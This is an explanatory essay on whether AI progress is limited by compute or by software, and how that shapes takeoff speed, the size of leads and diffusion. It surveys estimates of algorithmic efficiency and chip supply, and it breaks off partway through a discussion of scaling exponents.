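# Compute-Bound and Software-Bound AI Progress: Effects on Takeoff Speed, Lead Size and Diffusion

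## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence has improved over the past fifteen years for two broad reasons. Developers have used more computing hardware, and they have found better ways of using it. To forecast when very capable AI will arrive, it helps to know which of the two limits progress. A less familiar claim is that the limiting factor also affects how suddenly AI will pass human ability, how far ahead the leading developer will be, and how soon others will have equally capable AI.

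If hardware is the limit, researchers have more good ideas than they can try, and the pace of progress depends on how many chips they can get. Chip factories take years to build, so AI should then move past human level fairly slowly. The developers with the most chips should lead until their rivals can buy or make as many.

If AI progress is limited by ideas, there is already enough hardware and only a better method is missing. Whoever finds that method can apply it at once to existing machines, so AI may pass human level quickly. But the method can also leave a company through a published paper or an employee who resigns, and a rival who learns it doesn't need a new factory to use it. Leads should therefore shrink and change hands, and capability should spread fast.

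The first case is a *compute-bound* world and the second is a *software-bound* world. Software here means everything other than hardware that makes AI better, including training data. The claim is about tendencies, and several of its terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

### Training and running a model

A modern AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In the basic version, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, measures the error in its predictions, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model after training is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the computer works out a reply to a user's question.

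Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Each use of the model takes far less compute than training it, and a developer with enough hardware can run a great many copies at once.

Both activities use *compute*, a word that refers both to hardware and to the number of operations it performs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the hardware as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetical operation on numbers with a decimal point. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the compute used in the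 largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010.

Developers also need compute for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for training models, compute for experiments, and compute for running models that help with research. A developer can have enough for one of these uses and too little for another. A shortage of compute for experiments is a special case because it slows the search for better software.

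### Effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It doubles when half the compute gives the same result. Pilz and colleagues report that by 2019, better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, by 97.7%, or a factor of about 44. The name "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, suggests that much of the gain in recent language models may have come from better data.

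To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers multiply them. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the formula

effective compute = software × physical compute

If a developer trains a model on four times as many chips as before, for the same length of time, with methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises 12-fold. The developer gets roughly the model that the old methods would have produced with 12 times the chips. Because these multiples soon become unwieldy, researchers count in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. A 12-fold increase is about 1.1 OOMs, with 0.6 from the chips and 0.5 from the methods.

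On this scale, contributions add up, and so do growth rates. Davidson splits physical compute further into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software, hardware price-performance and spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that compute contributed about 7 OOMs to language model progress over a decade and algorithms more than 4, for a total of at least 11.

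Forethought estimates that, if the recent relationship between OOMs and capability holds, 12 OOMs would produce roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (two generations of OpenAI's language model), or about 3 OOMs per jump. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a model's measured performance can improve smoothly while a particular skill, such as solving coding problems, appears abruptly.

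The multiplication is a simplification, because a software improvement can be worth a different factor at different scales. In an example from Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design (the LSTM) in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Only someone with a lot of compute gets the full benefit of such an improvement. Where such improvements dominate, hardware progress and software progress are harder to separate, and so are the claim's two worlds.

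### Takeoff speed

*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Authors choose different start and end points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy institute RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, compares two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Sarma and colleagues note that the two definitions can give different answers if capability grows quickly inside a laboratory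 before anyone deploys it.

Davidson measures something earlier than Bostrom does. His clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops when it could automate all of them. So it stops about where Bostrom's starts. The method is useful all the same, because it turns takeoff into a journey:

takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed

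The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the first point to the second, and the speed is how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the distance is 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He estimates that human effort and investment alone would add 0.5 OOM a year, which would cover 4 OOMs in eight years. When his model includes AI's help with the research and the wider economy, as well as uncertainty in the inputs, the median time falls to about three years. He expects superintelligence to follow in less than a year.

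The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses another pair of endpoints. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports the group's estimate that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's three years covers a different interval, so the two figures are not competing estimates.

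A fast takeoff also does not require a sudden jump. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that continuous progress could still complete the takeoff in under a year if the slope is steep enough. The slope depends on which input limits progress. If compute is the limit, effective compute cannot grow much faster than the supply of chips allows.

### Two units for a lead

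A *lead* is the leader's advantage over the next developer or country, measured in time (e.g. six months) or in capability (e.g. half an order of magnitude of effective compute). One measure can grow while the other shrinks.

Consider two developers on the same path, one six months behind the other. The gap in capability is the growth rate multiplied by the delay:

| Growth of effective compute | Delay | Gap in effective compute |
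|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year | 6 months | 0.5 OOM (about 3 times) |
| 10 OOMs a year | 6 months | 5 OOMs (100,000 times) |

The first row is close to recent experience, since Forethought, drawing on Epoch AI, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The second is an extreme case. For comparison, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a median of about 6 OOMs for the first year after AI takes over AI research completely, if people go as fast as they can. At that pace, a six-month delay amounts to 3 OOMs, or one GPT-sized jump by Forethought's conversion, compared with a sixth of a jump at the recent pace.

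In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this effect to argue that if technology moves ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead is worth what a thirty-year lead was worth then, which might have been enough to conquer the world. He thought a leading project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying would not speed up tenfold along with research.

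He later found a mistake in it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world.) If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the two are like identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, which reaches both projects, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

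Suppose the follower starts half an OOM behind and all further progress reaches both developers at once. The gap then stays at half an OOM. If effective compute grows 1 OOM a year, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position; at 10 OOMs a year, it needs 18 days. Faster progress can therefore turn a six-month lead into a very large gap or shorten it to weeks, depending on how much of the progress the two developers share.

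Hardware advantages are naturally measured in OOMs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If tenfold spending bought tenfold training compute, and the software were equal, the lead would be 1 OOM. It would stay 1 OOM as long as the ratio of chips stayed the same, regardless of changes in software that everyone shares. The lead would amount to a year at the recent rate of growth and about five weeks at the extreme rate.

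### Diffusion

*Diffusion* here means the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. Sarma and colleagues use the word in another common sense, for the speed at which AI transforms the economy and society. If a thousand hospitals rent the same model from one company, AI has spread through the economy, but the company still has no rival. Diffusion between developers has happened when someone else can produce or hold an equally good model.

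Diffusion can happen through falling costs. Pilz and colleagues recount that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved. Diffusion can also happen suddenly, when a developer publishes a model's parameters (making it an *open-weights* model) or a thief steals them. A lead is measured only against the nearest rival, while diffusion covers everyone further back, so a leader could be two months ahead of one competitor and still years ahead of any small company.

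### The links in the argument

The claim runs from one cause, the input that limits progress, to three effects. Each link has its own authors.

- From the limit to speed. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010): human-level AI that arrives as soon as hardware permits should take off gradually, while AI that had to wait for software would find spare hardware ready for it. A newer form of the argument, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines, is that AI researchers cannot speed up AI research for long if every advance also needs more compute.

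- From the limit to the lead. Pilz and colleagues argue that those who invest most in compute stay ahead even when everyone has the same software. Kokotajlo supplied the other half, on how hoarding and leaks decide the fate of a lead in ideas.

- From the limit to diffusion. Epoch AI observes that if many developers can easily replicate an innovation, one laboratory's breakthrough soon becomes another's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws a related conclusion from experiments with small language models: restrictions on hardware may slow progress, but they cannot prevent every gain that comes from algorithms.

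The last step is to combine these links into the claim that a single cause produces all three effects. None of these authors makes the whole argument, which combines parts of their work that do not fit together perfectly. Forethought, for example, expects a software-only explosion of progress to concentrate power more than any other kind, in the hands of whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. This conflicts somewhat with the idea that software leads are the ones that change hands. Both could be right, because software may leak within six months, but at 10 OOMs a year the leader would by then have advanced another 5 OOMs.

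## Three meanings of compute-bound and software-bound

These authors are hard to reconcile partly because they ask different questions. Someone who calls AI progress compute-bound may mean that bigger training runs produced most of the recent gains, that a shortage of chips would stop AI from speeding up its own research, or that the method for human-level AI will be ready before the hardware is. One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two.

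| Question | Test | Compute-bound if | Software-bound if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input produced most of the recent gains? | Give past developers today's chips without today's methods, then the reverse | The chips bring most of the gain | The methods bring most of the gain |
| Which input would stop automated research from accelerating? | Keep the number of chips fixed while AI does more and more of the research | Progress slows for lack of compute | Progress keeps speeding up |
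| Which ingredient of human-level AI arrives last? | Compare the date when someone found the method with the date when enough hardware for it existed | The hardware came later | The method came later |

### Past gains

One way to compare the contributions of compute and algorithms is to ask how much better the models of 2013's developers would have been with the chips of 2023 but none of the newer methods, and how much better with the newer methods but only their old chips. The previous section estimated that compute contributed about 7 OOMs over a decade and algorithms more than 4, so on that estimate compute accounts for a little under two thirds of the progress.

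The answer also depends on which gains one counts. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences among the best models to training compute. Among less capable models, better methods substantially reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. So compute could explain who has the best model, while software explains how soon others have enough compute to match last year's best.

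An input's contribution to past gains depends on both how much of it developers added and how useful it is. Suppose a company increases its number of chips a hundredfold over ten years but keeps the same 20 researchers. The added chips will account for nearly all the gains that came from adding inputs. But the company never tried hiring 2,000 researchers, so its history is little evidence of what they would have achieved.

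### Acceleration

The acceleration question is what would happen if research effort grew but the number of chips did not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which technology grows faster the more advanced it already is, while all outside inputs stay constant. For example, with the same chips and human staff, progress is accelerating if algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, then in five, then in four, and slowing if the doublings take six months, then eight, then eleven.

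Progress can fade because compute is limited or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. To tell which, one would have to repeat the test with more chips and see whether the pace recovers. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole company, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, neither input can replace the other.

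Estimates of how readily research labour can replace compute vary widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 2.58 in its basic model (values above 1 mean labour can readily replace compute). It falls to about zero if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If the higher figure is right, compute could account for 80–90% of differences at the frontier and research labour could still replace it at the margin. Progress would then be compute-bound by the test of past gains but could still be software-bound by the test of acceleration.

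It also matters which compute is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a developer with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of hardware for running automated ones. A software-driven intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. But he leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so his result covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

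The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen prefer to ask about an outcome, namely whether AI capable of taking over the world will arrive before AI has helped raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They put the chance at about 60% if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. Developers might reach this outcome without self-sustaining acceleration, either by buying up the capacity of factories that now make phone chips or through a single large boost from automating research. A lack of self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not guarantee a slow takeoff.

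### The last ingredient

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument that several AI researchers had made in different forms. According to this argument, hardware more powerful than the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and the software will follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The weak step is the assumption that good hardware soon brings good software. If it doesn't, software would arrive last. For example, the hardware could be ready in 2030 and the software not until 2045, which would give chips another 15 years to improve.

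This test is hard to apply because the amount of hardware needed depends on the method. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, and estimates that a human learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. A method as efficient as human learning would therefore need only a hundred-thousandth of the hardware. We have to apply the test to the method that actually worked, which nobody can do in advance. If methods improve in many small steps that each slightly lower the hardware needed, the necessary hardware and method arrive at roughly the same time, and the test gives no clear answer.

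This answer can also differ from the other two. For example, larger machines might produce most of the improvement every year for decades, while the lack of one idea still prevents human-level AI.

### Software that crawls and software that explodes

"Software-limited" and "software intelligence explosion" describe different situations. In Shulman and Sandberg's usage, software-limited means that progress has to wait for rare insights, which come one after another. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg says that 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. He also notes that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software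 faster and faster on a fixed set of chips.

Shulman and Sandberg's bottleneck and a software explosion both count as software-bound because progress comes from better software, and extra chips alone would do little. If the bottleneck is real, we should see slow, irregular progress for many years and then a breakthrough that few people expected. A software explosion should give more warning, because AI would first take over a growing share of research, and software gains would speed up as it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This may be an early sign of a software explosion, but it measures an input and doesn't show that algorithms are improving any faster.

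The two can also happen in sequence, with a late breakthrough setting off an explosion, but there is some tension between them. If 10,000 human researchers cannot speed up an insight, 10,000 copies of an AI with human-level ability may not either. For the explosion to follow, the AI would have to think faster or better than people, or the problems after the breakthrough would have to be easier than the ones before it.

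### Hard cases

Some algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, as the transformer did in Epoch AI's example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls such progress scale-dependent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose both start at 10 and later reach 100, so capability rises from 100 to 10,000, or 2 OOMs. If the developer adds compute first, capability rises to 1,000, and improving the algorithms then raises it to 10,000. If the developer improves the algorithms first, capability stays at 100 until the developer adds compute, so compute seems to account for all 2 OOMs. Compute's share of the gain is half or all, depending on the order, so the test of past gains has no single answer.

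This world is compute-bound under the acceleration test, because with *T* stuck at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000 however good the algorithms become. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that much real progress has also depended on scale, though far less strongly than in the formula. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do large training runs. If their number of chips stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs.

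Experiments that use a lot of compute are harder to classify. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. When such an experiment leads to a better algorithm, the improvement counts as software under the test of past gains, even though finding it took compute. For this reason, a reader replying to Greenblatt and Mallen objects to asking how much progress is algorithmic. Another comment in the same discussion gives a guess, based partly on poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. If so, compute for experiments matters a good deal, but researchers can adapt to having less of it.

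Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer has one AI write text, code or worked solutions, keeps the good ones, and trains another AI on them. Forethought counts this as software, but generating the data uses compute that a tally of the final training run would leave out. The acceleration test depends on whether the developer can make enough good data on its existing chips while also running its experiments. The finished dataset can spread like any other software, because a follower who obtains it doesn't have to generate it again.

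Reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) almost reverse that pattern. The technique is software, and Greenblatt and Mallen treat its appearance in 2024 as an example of a large algorithmic advance. Forethought cites an estimate that certain improvements made after the main training were each equivalent to increasing effective compute 5 to 30 times. But a reasoning model uses extra compute every time it answers a hard question. A follower who learns the technique can build such a model but may lack the compute to run many copies of it, so the knowledge spreads more easily than the ability to use it at scale.

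AI-designed chips add compute, so they fall outside a software intelligence explosion, which is defined by compute staying fixed, even if AI does all the design work. Forethought puts them in a separate category. Existing factories can make the new designs, which avoids the years needed to build new factories, but adapting a factory to the new technology and producing a useful number of chips still takes many months. Such progress should be faster than waiting for new factories and slower than changing a training method. It also requires companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that make chips or chipmaking machines, so one AI developer could not easily do it alone.

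### Stock, flow and share

"More compute" can mean a larger *stock* (the chips that already exist), a larger *flow* (the chips that factories make each year) or a larger *share* (a developer's or country's fraction of the world total).

The stock of chips matters most in a takeoff that lasts weeks or months, because few new chips can be made in that time. The existing chips then determine how many copies of an AI can run and how many experiments those copies can do. If takeoff lasts for years, the flow of new chips matters more, because most of the chips in use at the end will have been made after it began.

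A developer's share of the world's chips affects the size of its lead, because a hardware lead in OOMs depends on the ratio between developers' chip stocks. Diffusion depends more on a follower's own stock. A university with a thousandth of a per cent of the world's chips can still train a given model if those chips are enough.

Flow changes share over time, and it can do so quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a country holds 80% of the capacity today but gets only half of what factories add from now on. Ignoring chips that wear out, its share would develop as follows:

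| Growth of world capacity | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 80% | 59% | 53% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 80% | 70% | 63% |

At the faster rate of growth, a three-month software explosion would leave this country with about 72%, still more than twice as much as everyone else combined. After a two-year takeoff, it would have only slightly more than everyone else combined. A slowdown in chip production would help the country, because rivals would catch up more slowly.

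### Limits on memory and power

The limiting input can change, as the supply of memory chips shows. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that high-bandwidth memory competes with ordinary computer memory for the same silicon wafers, and that three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, which includes both kinds. *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that the head of SK Hynix, one of the three, expects the shortage to be at its worst in 2027.

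Buyers of memory also report a shortage, so the evidence doesn't come only from a seller with an interest in predicting scarcity. *Dell warnt vor verschärfter Speicherkrise* (Gerke) reports that Dell has about $95 billion of orders for AI servers and cannot fill them promptly because it lacks memory. Some of the factories that should relieve the shortage won't reach full output until 2029 or 2030.

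Supply can grow fast during a shortage, because a shortage means only that buyers want more than factories can make. A shortage does show that money cannot quickly buy more compute, and it also affects who gets the supply. SK Hynix has already signed long-term agreements for over half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Without such an agreement, a developer's share may fall even if it can pay the market price.

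Power is a separate limit, since chips can't be used without electricity. In Britain, applications to connect to the grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly because of data centres, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a technology executive. He warns that many applicants are reserving places for projects they may never build, so the figure overstates real demand. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

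This could change the answer to the acceleration question partway through a takeoff, though it doesn't alter which input produced past gains. In one of Forethought's scenarios, progress is software-bound while software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude, then becomes compute-bound when software improvement slows and further progress has to wait for more and better chips.

The change could also go the other way. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility that today's investment in memory will end in overcapacity. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in a similar downturn in 2023. If the new factories opened just as demand fell, hardware would be cheap and plentiful, and a later software breakthrough could spread across a large stock of idle chips.

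## How much of AI progress has come from compute and how much from algorithms

Researchers can check claims about past gains against rough data on when each model came out, how much compute its training took and how well it did on standard tests. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Estimates of software gains range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

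### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists infer technological progress from growth that extra labour and machinery don't explain. The simplest method measures capability on a scale where it rises in proportion to training compute if methods stay the same, then divides the rise in capability by the rise in compute. If capability rises 12-fold while compute rises fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. That figure also includes the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime, such as the training data.

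Researchers commonly estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in one of two ways. One is to pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the results. If the least compute used to reach that score fell from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP one year to 10<sup>23</sup> the next, efficiency grew tenfold. The other is to fit a statistical model to all the AI models, with compute and release date as inputs. The fit shows how much better a model does if it comes out a year later with the same compute, and how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement.

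Developers can isolate the effect of a single change to their own methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models, all trained with the developer's usual recipe. A curve fitted to the results shows how much compute that recipe needs to reach any given error. The developer then changes one thing, trains again, and uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error. If the old recipe would have needed 1.2 times as much compute as the new one, the change is worth a factor of 1.2. Historical data don't allow this comparison, because architecture, data and compute usually all changed from one model to the next.

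### The rates

The growth of training compute is fairly well established. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes a similar figure to hardware improving about 1.5-fold a year and spending growing 2.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth at about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute.

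*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the usual starting point for estimates of software progress. According to Tadepalli's summary, it covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that every 8.4 months developers needed only half as much compute to do equally well, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The real uncertainty is larger. A co-author, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

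That paper covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, takes in some of the gains from later training. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, and then assumes that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. Ho and his co-authors estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family shared a recipe and differed only in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

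The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone would give fourfold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 family 20-fold. Across all three model families, the uncertainty range is from no progress to 50-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

This range matters a great deal for the split. If compute grows fourfold a year, its share of the growth in effective compute, counted in OOMs, would be:

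| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 67% |
| 3-fold a year | 56% |
| 10-fold a year | 38% |
| 50-fold a year | 26% |

So the best guess makes software the larger contributor, but the evidence also allows compute to have contributed twice as much as software.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress. The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. That estimate is for *catch-up progress*, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has first reached it.

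*Frontier progress* is how much advances in software improve the best existing models. Measuring it directly would require knowing how much compute the methods of, say, 2020 would have needed to match the best model of 2025. Nobody has trained a model that good with the older methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

MIRI used the line-drawing method on models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten tests. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold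 in a year.

There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress:

- A follower can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. Epoch AI mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the compute. This can't produce a model better than any that exists in the same way, because there is no better teacher to learn from.
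- Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, and they may also learn how it was done.
- The first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than necessary. Grok 3 opened one of MIRI's capability levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Nobody had made a week's worth of enormous discoveries.

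The measured catch-up also overstates the real saving in compute. Newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the tests. Reasoning models need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer, which MIRI's calculation leaves out.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold a year, and the reader withdrew that objection. But the reader still thought the method unreliable, because the rates at single capability levels ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Their forecasts for the following year were similar. The author predicted about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the reader about 13-fold. So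 catch-up progress is probably well above threefold a year, but the figure of 60 deserves little confidence.

### Who has the best model, and why

The most detailed attempt to divide up the gains is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to four factors: its training compute, its release period, its developer (the "secret sauce"), and a remainder specific to that model.

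They then used the fit to compare the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score about 15% after correction for guessing. The table gives the contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), and on this scale they add up, apart from rounding.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring about 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
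|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the left column, the extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the right column, better software made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and about half of that software improvement came from methods that only some developers had. The same data can therefore show frontier progress coming mainly from compute and catch-up progress coming mainly from software.

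The left column depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the rest of the fit stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 1.9, which would still be the largest part. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, and compute remained the main driver at the frontier.

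The study is less informative about the proprietary techniques of the leading companies. The largest advantage it finds is for Microsoft, which gets 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers do. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are almost as large as the estimates. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

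*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a much more even split between compute and software at the frontier. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better software at constant compute would have produced about 0.3 of that. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year, which fits the direct measurements well. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, while every model that advanced the Rosetta Stone frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the biggest factor.

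### Algorithms that need scale

So far this accounting has treated a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier. Whether that is right depends on how a model's error falls as compute grows. After subtracting the part of the error that no amount of training can remove, the usual relationship is

error = *a* × *T*<sup>−α</sup>

where *T* is training compute. A new method can lower the constant *a*, raise the exponent α, or both. As *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) explains, lowering the constant cuts the compute bill by the same proportion in small and large training runs, whereas raising the exponent cuts it by more the larger the run. If only the exponent improves, the old method needs *T*<sup>r − 1</sup> times as much compute to match the new one, up to a constant, where *r* is the new exponent divided by the old. With an exponent a quarter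 larger, the saving grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found only negligible changes in the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concluded the opposite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using experiments instead of historical records. They started from the earlier paper's estimate that pretraining had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

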